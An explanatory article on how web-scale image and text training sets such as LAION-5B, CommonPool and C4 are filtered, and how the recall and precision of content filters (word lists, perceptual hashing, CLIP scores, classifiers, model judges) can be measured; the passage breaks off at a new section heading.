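# How filtering and selecting training data shapes what AI models learn and what auditors can find

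## How web training sets are built and inspected

Training-data filtering uses rules or other models to select the items a machine-learning model learns from. Developers of image generators and language models gather billions of pictures and pages from the web and discard most of them before training begins. The *candidate pool* is the collection that exists before a given filter runs. A *content filter* removes items because of what they depict or say, such as nudity or weapons knowledge. A *quality filter* keeps items that developers expect to improve a model's general performance, such as photographs with captions that describe them.

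These choices shape both what a model learns and what an inspector can see. Anyone who later wants to know what a dataset contains has to work with the items that survived selection and whatever scores, flags and links the makers published. The strength of each effect has to be measured, and it depends on how the makers built the dataset.

### From a web crawl to a captioned image

Much of the research on this subject concerns two public collections of captioned images, LAION-5B and CommonPool, and one of text, C4. All three are built from data collected by Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) put a recent snapshot at about 300 tebibytes of data from around 3 billion pages.

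When Common Crawl covers a web page with a picture, such as a garden shop's photograph of a geranium, its metadata files hold a link to the picture and, if the site supplied one, an alt text, which is a short description for screen readers and for browsers that cannot display the picture. Dataset makers use the alt text as the caption and download the picture from the site's server. They skip pictures without alt text, and fewer than 40% of images on the web have it, according to *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's investigation of the image dataset LAION-5B. Many alt texts are also poor descriptions. Sellers on the shopping platform Shopify, the source of 140 million image-caption pairs in LAION-5B, often write them to rank higher in Google's results, and the slide-sharing site SlidePlayer seems to fill them in automatically with the text of the slides.

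So the makers need a way to tell whether "red geranium in a clay pot" really goes with the picture, and they need it for billions of pairs. They use CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two parts, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Both lists have the same length, so one can treat them as two arrows in the same space and measure how nearly they point the same way. The usual measure is the cosine similarity,

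$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 for arrows with the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. For an image and its caption, this number is the pair's *CLIP score*.

The embeddings get their meaning from training. OpenAI used 400 million image-caption pairs, which it has not released, and fed them to the model in batches. Write $s_{ij}$ for the (scaled) similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch. Training pushes up the fraction

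$$\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}},$$

the weight of the true caption among all the captions in the batch, and does the same for each caption among the images. After enough batches the geranium photograph lies close to the words "red geranium". It also lies close to other photographs of geraniums, and for this reason the same numbers later serve for searching a dataset.

Buschek and Thorp found that the highest CLIP scores tend to go to pictures with the caption's own words printed in them, so a high score does not guarantee that the caption describes the picture well. They also found that only 22,645 pairs in LAION-5B score above 0.5.

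### Where the images disappear

LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-5B with CLIP as its main quality filter. Schuhmann and colleagues first dropped image-caption pairs with very short captions or very small image files. They then removed pairs with a CLIP similarity score below 0.28 if the caption was in English, or below 0.26 otherwise. This step cut some 50 billion pairs to 5.85 billion. By Buschek and Thorp's count, raising the thresholds by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs, or 16% of the dataset.

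The LAION-5B team removed material that it took to be illegal, but left other offensive images in and tagged them so that each user could decide whether to include them. About 3% of the images are tagged NSFW ("not safe for work", meaning sexual or otherwise explicit). For each image-caption pair, the published dataset contains a link to the image, the caption, the image's dimensions, its CLIP score, and scores for NSFW content and watermarks. It doesn't include the images themselves; according to its documentation, "We do not save the raw data". If a website deletes a photograph, developers who later train on LAION-5B and people who later inspect it can no longer get the photograph from the dataset's link.

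CommonPool came a year later, from a partly overlapping group. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a competition in which everyone trains the same model in the same way and competes on the choice of data rather than the model. CommonPool provided the large, deliberately unrefined candidate pool this required.

| Stage | Image-caption pairs left | Public record of what dropped out |
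|---|---|---|
| Distinct link-caption pairs in snapshots from 2014 to 2022 | about 88 billion | not applicable |
| Download attempted | about 40 billion | none |
| Download succeeded | about 16.8 billion | none |
| NSFW filter on captions and images | about 13.6 billion | none: links withheld, scores deleted |
| Removal of near-copies of test images | about 13.1 billion | none: scores deleted |
| Random draw, released as CommonPool | 12.8 billion | none |
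| Quality filter, released as DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | complete: CommonPool with its CLIP scores |

This sequence includes two kinds of deduplication. The first compares only links and captions, so the same photograph on two websites stays in the dataset twice. The second compares the pictures themselves, but only against the test images the competition uses to rank models, because a model trained on those images would score too well.

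The last row shows why developers filter. Gadre and colleagues took the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores and kept only those whose pictures resemble the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A model trained on the remaining ninth of the pool classified 79.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on the whole pool with the same amount of computation.

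Outsiders can inspect the quality filter by comparing the 1.4 billion pairs it kept with the original 12.8 billion. For the NSFW filter, they can check only what it let through. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) found large numbers of images from sexually explicit websites in CommonPool. Outsiders cannot check the roughly 3 billion rejected pairs for harmless pictures, because Gadre and colleagues withheld the links for safety. That is reasonable, since the list would double as a directory of explicit material. An outsider could in principle rebuild the rejected part from Common Crawl, but that would take tens of billions of downloads, and more of the links have gone dead over time.

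### Where the text disappears

The clinic's page needs fewer steps, because the snapshot already contains its words. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, as training data for the language model T5. Its makers filtered the April 2019 snapshot with fixed rules, whereas LAION used a model's score. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and counts their effects. The rules delete every line that lacks a final punctuation mark or has fewer than three words, which removes menus and buttons. They also delete whole documents that have fewer than five sentences, contain placeholder text, or have less than a 99% estimated probability of being English. The makers also removed duplicates, and all these steps together act as a quality filter.

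The contraception page would probably pass these rules. The content filter then removes an entire document if it contains even one word from a list of "bad" words, which includes "sex".

Of 1.1 billion English documents, 395 million passed every filter applied before the word list, and 365 million of those also passed the word list. The list therefore removed about 8% of the documents it was applied to, but 21% of the tokens (roughly, words), or 42 billion of 198 billion. The deleted documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. This is to be expected when one listed word is enough to delete a document, because a longer document is more likely to contain one.

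These calculations are possible only because Dodge and colleagues host three versions of the corpus, one without cleaning, one without the word-list filter, and one with all the filters applied. The clinic's page is missing from the fully filtered version but still readable in the one without the word-list filter. When they grouped 100,000 documents that the word list had removed, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Nobody could run that check on CommonPool's NSFW filter. C4 is also more durable than a list of links because each record contains the text itself, along with its web address and the time of the crawl, according to *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* (2021).

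### The final mixture and what a model makes of it

After filtering, developers usually combine several collections in chosen shares, which affect how much each item counts in training. According to Dodge and colleagues, filtered Common Crawl text made up 60% of the data for OpenAI's GPT-3 and English Wikipedia 3%. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that C4 made up 19.48% of the training data for a finance language model and a fresh copy of Wikipedia 3.35%. The model's developers added C4 although it overlaps with another collection of web text in the mixture, so some pages that C4's makers had reduced to one copy could well have appeared twice. Repetition also increases how much images count. In the DataComp competition, the largest models are trained on 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats, whatever the size of the dataset, so each image-text pair in DataComp-1B is used about nine times.

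Shares matter because a generative model, one that produces text or images, tends to reproduce the proportions of its training data. A small calculation shows why. Imagine 100 documents with the words "the nurse said that", followed in 80 of them by "she" and in 20 by "he". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that really came. If $q$ is the probability of "she", the average penalty is

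$$-0.8\ln q-0.2\ln(1-q),$$

and it is smallest at $q=0.8$, exactly the share in the data. Now let a filter keep only half of the "she" documents and all the "he" documents. Their *pass rates*, the shares of each group that the filter keeps, are 50% and 100%. Forty documents of one kind and twenty of the other remain, and the best value of $q$ falls to two thirds, although the filter's designer may never have thought about nurses.

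Image generators learn differently, typically by removing noise from pictures, but they also tend to reproduce the proportions in their training data. Later training on other data can shift the output, and so can the generation settings. In the extreme case, the training data contain no usable examples of something. Gadre and colleagues, for instance, do not expect image generators trained on CommonPool to produce recognisable human faces, because their download tool blurs every face it detects.

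### Measuring a filter

In a hypothetical set of 100 images, 10 show weapons, so the *prevalence* of weapons is 10%. A filter flags 12 images, 8 of which show weapons. Its *precision*, the share of flagged images that show weapons, is 8 of 12, or 67%. Its *recall*, the share of weapon images that it flags, is 8 of 10, or 80%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of images without weapons that it flags, is 4 of 90, or 4.4%.

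Precision is easy to check because someone only has to look at the 12 flagged images. Checking recall means searching the other 88 for the two weapons the filter missed. Two filters with the same precision can have very different recall, and someone who checked only the flagged images would rate them as equal. When Gadre and colleagues chose a tool for finding near-copies of test images, they compared a specialised model with CLIP on a public benchmark. With thresholds set to give each a precision of 0.9, the specialised model had a recall of 0.8 and CLIP had a recall of 0.02.

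### Who looks, and with what

A *dataset audit* is an inspection of a training set to find out what it contains. The curators who built the set are best placed to audit it, because only they can see the candidates, scores and rejected items at every stage, if they kept them.

Outside auditors with access to a dataset see the version its curators released. Hong and colleagues had the DataComp collection from before and after CLIP filtering, so they could measure which groups of people the filter excludes. Outsiders with access to LAION-5B found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in it, and LAION then took the dataset down in December 2023.

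Other outsiders have no access to the dataset. They can query the finished model or read whatever summary its developer provides. For CLIP, the public knows the number of training pairs and roughly how OpenAI searched for them, but cannot examine any pair knowing that it was used in training. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that closed datasets make a systematic investigation of a model's behaviour "very hard or even impossible". A written summary could provide some of the missing information if it documented the excluded data as well as the included data, as Dodge and colleagues recommend.

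LAION-5B is too large for anyone to inspect image by image. Buschek and Thorp calculated that viewing each image for one second, as a full-time job, would take 781 years. Auditors therefore search the dataset, and LAION published a search index built on CLIP embeddings. The NSFW tags are based on CLIP embeddings too. LAION also used CLIP to select the images, so a kind of picture that CLIP represents badly might be both less likely to enter the dataset and harder to find there with either tool. However, LAION filtered with a small version of CLIP and built the index with a larger one, which may make different mistakes.

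## How images and text are searched and selected by content

Developers who want to keep explicit pictures out of a training set and auditors who want to find them in one mostly use the same tools. Each tool needs a different input, and much of what it misses follows from that input. A word list needs only a caption, hash matching needs fingerprints of known pictures, and a classifier needs labelled examples.

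### Lists of addresses and words

The filter that needs the least computing compares an item's web address or words with a list. It produces no score, and a single match usually decides the outcome. In C4, for example, a page is deleted if it contains one listed word. A computer can check billions of captions this way without downloading a picture.

Developers can also use lists to find items to include. OpenAI gathered CLIP's training pairs with 500,000 web queries, according to Hong and colleagues, so a subject that none of the queries covered was unlikely to enter the collection.

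The words attached to a picture are an unreliable guide to what it shows. An explicit photograph with the alt text "IMG_2041" passes any word list, while a list that contains "breast" rejects a poster about breast cancer screening. Address lists work poorly for large hosting sites, where holiday photos and pornography can share a domain, and they miss sites that are newer than the list.

For this reason people often use words only to narrow a search, then use another method to identify matches. Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* describes a 2018 study by the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit. For twelve weeks the non-profit searched YouTube for keywords such as "Caliphate" and compared the results with the fingerprints of 229 known ISIS videos. It found 1,348 uploads of those videos. The true number could be higher, because the comparison excluded any copies that the keyword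 search missed.

### Hash matching

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. In exact hashing, any change to the file produces an unrelated fingerprint. Farid shows that changing the first letter of a line of text from "A" to "a" changes the whole fingerprint in MD5, a common exact hash that turns any file into 32 characters. Two files with the same exact hash are almost certainly identical, but resizing a picture or saving it again produces a file that no longer matches the original.

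Perceptual hashing tolerates such changes. Its best-known example is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Farid developed in 2009 to find copies of known CSAM. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieces together how it probably works. The program converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels. It divides this tiny picture into 36 overlapping squares and measures in each how strongly the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically. That gives four numbers per square and 144 in total, each between 0 and 255. To compare two pictures with hashes $h$ and $g$, the program computes the distance

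$$d(h,g)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{144}(h_i-g_i)^2}$$

and reports a match if $d$ is below a threshold.

Steinebach knows of no official threshold, so each user has to choose one. He tested several on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. Each photograph was 400 pixels on its longest side. The table gives the share of edited copies that still matched their originals and the share of photographs that wrongly matched a different photograph.

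| | Threshold 150 | Threshold 200 | Threshold 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with heavy JPEG compression | 98.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Copy with 9 rows and columns cropped | 16.5% | 85.5% | 99.9% |
| Copy with 19 rows and columns cropped | 0% | 0.05% | 38.4% |
| False match with another photograph | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

Compression hardly affects matching, because the program shrinks the picture so much. Cropping shifts the grid of squares, so a trim that few viewers would notice can prevent a match. A higher threshold catches some cropped copies but also produces false matches. Steinebach considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise, though he expects services checking billions of pictures may need a lower one.

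Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel got worse results in that range in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. They hashed about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of the copies and falsely matched one pair of different pictures. At 175, it missed 17.8% and falsely matched 32 pairs. Steinebach made his copies with a fixed set of edits, whereas the face collection already contained its duplicates, which may differ in more varied ways. Neither test used CSAM, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that error rates on real CSAM may be somewhat lower.

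Official claims about false matches are far more favourable, and they disagree with each other. ICMEC, the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, puts the likelihood at 1 in 10 billion. A European Commission report puts it at no more than 1 in 50 billion, a figure Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace to a 2019 report by Farid that does not explain the estimate. It also matters whether a rate is per comparison or per picture. Some 200,000 photographs form about 20 billion pairs, so one false match among them is a rate of 1 in 20 billion comparisons, which is not far from the official figures. But a service compares each picture with a whole list, so at the same rate, checking a million face photographs against 300,000 known images would produce about 15 false matches. One false match is weak evidence for a rate, but the calculation shows how a tiny rate per comparison can become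 a noticeable one per picture.

On online platforms, human moderators look at the matches and make the final decision about a report, according to *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022). A dataset maker can be less careful, since a false match only removes one harmless picture from the dataset.

Hash matching cannot find new material at any threshold, because it compares whole pictures without identifying what they depict. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator, gives the example that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. The method also depends on the list of known images. Outsiders can hardly check such a list for mistakes if possessing the original pictures is a crime, and the organisations that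 run the lists decide who may use them.

### The CLIP-score rule

An embedding, unlike a hash, reflects what a picture depicts. The most common filter built on embeddings is the CLIP-score rule, which keeps a picture and its caption if the cosine similarity of their embeddings reaches a threshold.

Hong and colleagues list the CLIP score thresholds that datasets use. LAION-400M, the smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, uses 0.3, and LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, uses 0.28. DataComp instead keeps the best-scoring 30% of its pool, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.281 with the small version of CLIP and 0.243 with the large one. A threshold therefore means little unless the reader knows which model computed the scores.

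Even with the same model, how much a threshold removes depends on the pool. Using the small version of CLIP, LAION-5B kept about 12% of its pairs, while practically the same threshold as LAION's for English kept 30% of DataComp's pool. A fixed threshold keeps a larger share of a good pool than of a bad one, whereas a filter set to keep the top 30% keeps that share however bad the pool is.

Both teams chose their thresholds based on how well the resulting models performed on standard tests. The rule measures only whether a picture and its caption match, so a pornographic photograph with an accurate caption can score well, and a valuable photograph with a useless caption will probably score badly. Dataset developers who want to exclude explicit material therefore need a separate content filter.

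### Nearest-neighbour search

The same similarity can rank a whole dataset against a query. Someone types a description, CLIP turns it into an embedding, and the program returns the pictures whose embeddings lie closest. In Schuhmann and colleagues' examples from LAION-5B, the first result for "An armchair that looks like an apple" has the caption "Green Apple Chair", and the first for "pink photo of Tokyo" has the caption "pink, japan, aesthetic image". The query can also be a picture, which helps when the target is easier to show than to describe.

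The user limits the results either to a fixed number or to those above a certain similarity. A search for the 100 nearest pictures returns 100 pictures even if the dataset contains nothing relevant. A search can also miss relevant pictures. Someone who searches for "weapon" may get hundreds of product photographs of rifles and never reach a blurred picture of a kitchen knife in someone's hand. To find that picture, the user has to think of a query that lies closer to it.

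Comparing every pair of items is too slow for large collections, so search programs take shortcuts that miss some matches. OpenAI measured this loss when it removed near-duplicates from the training data of DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. With hundreds of millions of pictures, it would have had to check hundreds of quadrillions of pairs. OpenAI instead sorted the pictures into clusters of similar ones and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. On a small subset of the data, this found 85% of all duplicate pairs with 1,024 clusters. In the pairs it missed, the two pictures had been placed in different clusters. OpenAI therefore clustered the data five times, with different boundaries, and searched all five clusters to which each picture belonged, which raised the share found to 97%.

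The five clusterings together missed 3% of pairs. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed only $0.15^5$, or fewer than one pair in 10,000. Some pairs seem to be hard to find with any clustering, perhaps because the two pictures lie further apart. Repeating a search with small variations therefore helps, but less than one might expect.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns a category from examples. People label some pictures as explicit and others as harmless, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores fit the labels. A simple version takes a picture's embedding $u$ and computes

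$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot u+b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the score above which the filter removes a picture. Once a dataset maker has computed the embeddings for the CLIP-score rule, such a classifier costs almost nothing extra.

LAION used this method to produce its NSFW tags and also ran Q16, a similar classifier for a broader range of inappropriate content, including objects and symbols. It used another such model to filter for quality, selecting 120 million especially attractive pictures from LAION-5B.

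Unlike hash matching, classifiers can find new pictures, but they are reliable only for pictures like those in their training data. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compared image safety classifiers on real and AI-generated pictures. Classifiers trained only on real pictures, such as the widely used NudeNet, did worse on generated ones. This is a problem for anyone filtering a recent web crawl with an old classifier.

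A classifier's category can also differ from the one its user cares about. *Large image datasets* (2020) searched the 1.3 million images in ImageNet for misogynistic pictures, such as voyeuristic beach photographs. No classifier for these was available, so the paper used an NSFW classifier instead. The classifier assigns each picture probabilities for five classes, and the paper scored each picture by adding those for "porn", "sexy" and "hentai" (sexual drawings). It then kept the ImageNet categories with high average scores. Five volunteers went through the roughly 7,000 pictures that remained and agreed completely on 61.

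Less than 1% of the shortlist was therefore what they wanted, but it reduced an impossible task to one that five people could do. Explicit pictures in mostly harmless categories may have been left out before anyone looked at them.

### Quality classifiers for text

Developers filtering text use classifiers to find pages worth keeping. To avoid labelling millions of pages, they take their examples of good text from a *reference corpus*, a collection they already consider good. According to Hong and colleagues, OpenAI trained a quality filter for GPT-3 to recognise sources such as Wikipedia.

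In the usual design, the classifier gets equal numbers of pages from the reference corpus and from the raw crawl and learns to tell them apart. If it learns this perfectly, its score for a page $x$ is

$$q(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ are the probabilities of drawing such a page from the reference corpus and from the crawl. Suppose that the phrase "was born in" occurs on 30% of the reference pages and 3% of the crawled ones. If the classifier had nothing else to go on, a page with this phrase would score 10/11, or 0.91. "Add to basket", on 0.1% of the reference pages and 5% of the others, would give a score of 0.02. The developer then keeps the pages above a chosen score.

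This calculation does not measure whether a page is true or useful. A nurse's careful answer in a patients' forum may score poorly because it contains "I" and "you" and few dates, while a dull or false biography written like an encyclopedia entry scores well. The choice of reference corpus therefore largely determines what counts as quality.

### How OpenAI built the DALL·E 2 filters

Classifiers need examples of what they get wrong, but these are hard to find among hundreds of millions of pictures. OpenAI's account of the content filters for DALL·E 2 describes one way to collect them. To remove graphic violence and sexual content before training, the company combined a classifier for each with nearest-neighbour search.

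OpenAI first wrote a specification for each category, then gathered a few hundred examples that belonged to it and a few hundred that did not. A classifier trained on so few examples makes many mistakes, so the company improved it through rounds of labelling, each focused on pictures that the current version probably got wrong.

One kind of labelling round reduced false positives. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag nearly all violent or sexual pictures, along with many harmless ones, and had people label the flagged pictures. Most were harmless, so the labellers saw fewer disturbing pictures, and the classifier learned from the new labels not to flag similar harmless ones. Such a round cannot reveal violent pictures that the classifier misses, because nobody labels them.

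To find those misses, OpenAI used pictures that people had already labelled as violent or sexual. It trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each time leaving out a different part of the labelled pictures and then testing on that part. If versions trained without a picture tended to score it as harmless, the classifier was probably weak on similar pictures. OpenAI then searched the unlabelled pool for the nearest neighbours of each such picture and had people label them. With OpenAI's computing resources, the retraining and searching took minutes.

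Finally, OpenAI ran the classifiers on the whole dataset with a threshold that favoured recall over precision. It reasoned that developers can teach a model something new later with more data, but find it very hard to make a model forget what it has learned.

The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI says most of the removed pictures did not violate its content policy, so the filters' precision was below 50%. Because the dataset held hundreds of millions of pictures, OpenAI discarded millions of acceptable ones. The filters also removed a larger share of pictures with "woman" in the caption than of those with "man". OpenAI accepted lower precision to increase recall, but its account does not include a recall figure.

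The neighbour search can also miss a type of violence, because it starts from labelled pictures that the classifier gets wrong. If the type is missing from the initial examples and resembles nothing that the classifier flags, the search has no picture of it to start from. Labelling a random sample of the unflagged pictures could reveal such a type, but the sample would have to be very large if the type is rare.

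### Models as judges

Since about 2023, developers have been able to give a general-purpose model the written policy instead of labelled examples. They can send a picture, the definition of a category and a question to a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, and use its answer as the decision.

*SafeVision* (2025) describes such a pipeline for collecting unsafe pictures from LAION-400M to train a safety filter. Its developers first trained a conventional classifier on ten unsafe categories and ran it over the dataset to preselect pictures. They then gave four vision-language models each preselected picture, the definition of its category, and the question "According to the category definition, does the image belong to this category?" They kept a picture only if all four models answered yes.

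The conventional classifier is used to save money. Making four judgements on each of 400 million pictures, at a tenth of a second per judgement, would take one graphics processor five years. If the classifier passed on only 1% of the pictures, the work would take less than three weeks. However, any picture the classifier misses never reaches the better models.

Requiring all the models to agree reduces wrong selections but misses more true cases. If each of four models recognised 90% of the true cases and wrongly accepted 10% of the others, and their errors were independent, all four would accept 66% of the true cases and only 0.01% of the others. The models are likely to share some errors (two of the four in *SafeVision* come from the same family), so the reduction in wrong selections will be smaller. The rule is reasonable for collecting training examples, because missing a picture does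 little harm. A filter that has to keep unsafe pictures out would work better if it removed a picture whenever any one model flagged it.

Judges can also assess text. In *MSR-Align* (2025), GPT-4o checked examples meant to teach a vision-language model to reason about safety. Its checks included whether the final answer was safe and whether the reasoning applied the right rules from a written policy. The developers kept 11,930 examples, spread evenly over 20 categories so that common risks would not crowd out rare ones.

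How well such judges agree with people varies a lot. In *UnsafeBench*, GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless pictures in a test on hateful imagery and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones. Q16 also missed 58 of the hateful pictures that GPT-4V missed. Newer models may well do better, but a Gemini model's judgments also differed from people's in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026). The model checked whether laboratory images matched their descriptions and hazard labels. Two people then assessed a sample of 394 images and largely agreed with each other, but they accepted 125 images that Gemini had rejected, nearly a third of the sample.

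Those 125 images seem to have been hard. When the researchers gave them to a small hazard-detection model, it recognised only 19% of the hazardous scenes. If a judge removes difficult but correct examples, the remaining dataset is cleaner but also easier, and a model may look better on it than it should. The researchers plan to publish both the filtered and unfiltered datasets so that others can study what the judge rejected.

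### One photograph, several decisions

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital's website shows a patient's bare chest, with the alt text "breast reconstruction, six weeks after surgery". A developer wants to remove sexual content from a data pool that contains this picture.

| Method | Input | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Address list | the hospital's domain | keep |
| Word list that contains "breast" | the caption | remove |
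| Hash matching | the picture's fingerprint | keep, unless the list contains a copy |
| CLIP-score rule | picture and caption | keep, because they fit together |
| Search for "nude woman" | the picture's embedding | remove, if the search goes far enough down the ranking |
| NSFW classifier with a threshold for high recall | the picture | remove |
| Model judge, policy with a medical exception | picture, caption and policy | keep |
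| Model judge, policy against all nudity | picture, caption and policy | remove |

Two tools of the same type can also disagree. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports a test of three NSFW classifiers on artworks, in which every flag counted as a false positive. Their false-positive rates differed significantly on a collection of contemporary censored art. All three flagged a larger share of that collection than of a collection of nudes from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia.

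Some cases are unclear even after a person has looked at the picture. The search of ImageNet found a picture in the category "kimono" that showed exposed genitals. It was a work by the Japanese photographer Nobuyoshi Araki, on the border between erotic art and pornography. Whether a filter should remove it depends on what the developer wants to exclude, and some methods make that easier to specify than others. With a model judge, the developer can make an exception for art or medicine by adding a sentence to the policy, although the model may not apply it reliably. A classifier would need a new batch of labelled pictures. With a word list, the developer can only delete "breast" and accept whatever else then gets through.

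## How to measure what a filter misses and wrongly removes

Developers often measure a content filter's recall and false-positive rate on a few thousand labelled test items and then run the filter on hundreds of millions. The items it should remove are usually much rarer in a pool of web data than in the test set, so a filter that does very well on the test can do poorly on the pool even if both rates stay the same.

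### From a test set to a pool

Suppose a filter has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, and the prevalence of targets in the pool is $\pi$. The filter correctly removes a share $r\pi$ of the pool and wrongly removes a share $f(1-\pi)$. Its precision is therefore

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Among the items that the filter keeps, the share of targets is

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}=\frac{(1-r)\pi}{(1-r)\pi+(1-f)(1-\pi)}.$$

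Schuhmann and colleagues measured both error rates for an NSFW classifier they trained while building LAION-5B. Their test set had 1,000 hand-checked images in each of five classes. They counted "porn", "hentai" and "sexy" as NSFW, and "drawing" and "neutral" as harmless. The classifier caught 96.45% of the NSFW images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the harmless ones. The table compares this test with a hypothetical pool of one billion images, of which 1% are NSFW.

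| | Test set | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 5,000 | 1 billion |
| NSFW images | 3,000 | 10 million |
| NSFW images removed | 2,894 | 9.6 million |
| NSFW images left | 106 | 355,000 |
| Harmless images removed | 159 | 78.8 million |
| Precision | 95% | 11% |
| NSFW share of what is left | 5.5% | 0.04% |

The classifier has the same error rates in both columns. Precision falls because the pool has 99 harmless images for every NSFW one, so even a modest false-positive rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. Precision would be 1.2% if only 0.1% of the pool were NSFW, and 57% if 10% were.

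A developer might still be happy with this filter, which reduces the share of NSFW images about 26-fold and removes only 8% of the harmless ones. But 355,000 explicit images remain, and a model may learn from them. Developers who try to keep pictures of children out of training data face the same problem, because their detectors also miss some of the pictures.

Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case of rare targets in *mOSCAR*, their collection of web documents in 163 languages. They scanned its text for API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to online services, and flagged about 200,000 passages. They checked 1,000 of these and found only 2 that might be keys. They deleted all the flagged passages anyway, which is sensible if a leaked key does more harm than a missing passage.

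The LAION figures illustrate the arithmetic but do not apply to the NSFW tags in the published dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues later switched to a different classifier, based on CLIP embeddings. The published tags also cannot have the tested error rates across the whole dataset, because a filter with those rates would flag at least 7.96% of any pool, and only 3% of LAION-5B's images carry the tag.

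### Why recall is harder to measure

To estimate recall, reviewers have to search the unflagged images for misses, which are rare in a large pool. In the hypothetical pool above, a reviewer would have to check about 2,600 unflagged images to find one miss.

One alternative is to label a random sample of the whole pool and count how many of the targets in it the filter caught. The fewer targets the sample contains, the less one can conclude. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calculates the minimum for document review, where software helps people find the relevant files in a large collection. To show with 95% confidence that a search has found at least 80% of the relevant files, reviewers need at least 14 relevant files in their sample. With 13, a search that finds only 80% of relevant files would still catch them all with probability $0.8^{13}$, or 5.5%, which is above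 the 5% that 95% confidence allows. In a pool where 0.1% of the images are NSFW, reviewers would have to sample about 14,000 images to get 14 NSFW ones.

Futeral and colleagues used a method that takes fewer resources. They deleted every document in which their detectors flagged an image as NSFW, which removed 0.5% of the images. They then inspected 1,000 removed images and 1,000 remaining ones, and found that 63.4% of the removed images and none of the remaining ones were NSFW.

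The 63.4% is the precision of the whole procedure and not of the detectors, because a single flagged image also takes the harmless pictures in its document with it. The zero looks like proof that nothing got through, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If a share $p$ of the remaining images is NSFW, a random sample of $n$ images contains none of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest share that is still plausible is, by convention, the one at which this probability is 5%:

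$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives it the same way. For a clean sample of 1,000 images, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3%. *SignalCount* (2026), which estimates how many database records match a description, follows a less strict convention and sets the probability at 10%. The limit is then 2.3 divided by $n$, or 0.23% for the same sample.

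This limit leaves a lot of room for misses. The NSFW images that the procedure removed make up 63.4% of 0.5%, or 0.317% of all images. The NSFW images that it missed could make up as much as 0.3% of the other 99.5%, or 0.299% of all images. Recall could therefore be as low as

$$\frac{0.317}{0.317+0.299}\approx0.51.$$

If 0.3% of the finished collection were NSFW, it would contain nearly 3.5 million such images.

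The lowest recall that fits the sample reasonably well is about one half, and the true value may be much higher. The next table shows how likely a clean sample would be at different levels of recall, given what the procedure removed.

| True recall | NSFW share of the remaining images | Chance that 1,000 of them include none |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.003% | 97% |
| 90% | 0.035% | 70% |
| 75% | 0.11% | 35% |
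| 50% | 0.32% | 4% |
| 25% | 0.96% | 0.007% |

So the check practically rules out a recall of 25%, but it can hardly distinguish 90% from 99%. To show that recall was at least 90%, the team would have had to check about 8,500 of the remaining images and find no NSFW ones. For 99%, they would have had to check about 93,000 and find none.

This assumes that the team drew both samples at random, recognised every NSFW image and applied the same definition throughout, and that the 0.5% refers to the pool both samples came from. If many of the 1,000 remaining images came from the same documents, they would provide less evidence than 1,000 unrelated images, because pictures on one page tend to be alike. The sampling error in the 63.4% matters much less, because if the true figure were three points lower, the lower limit for recall would fall by about one point.

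### Test sets unlike the pool

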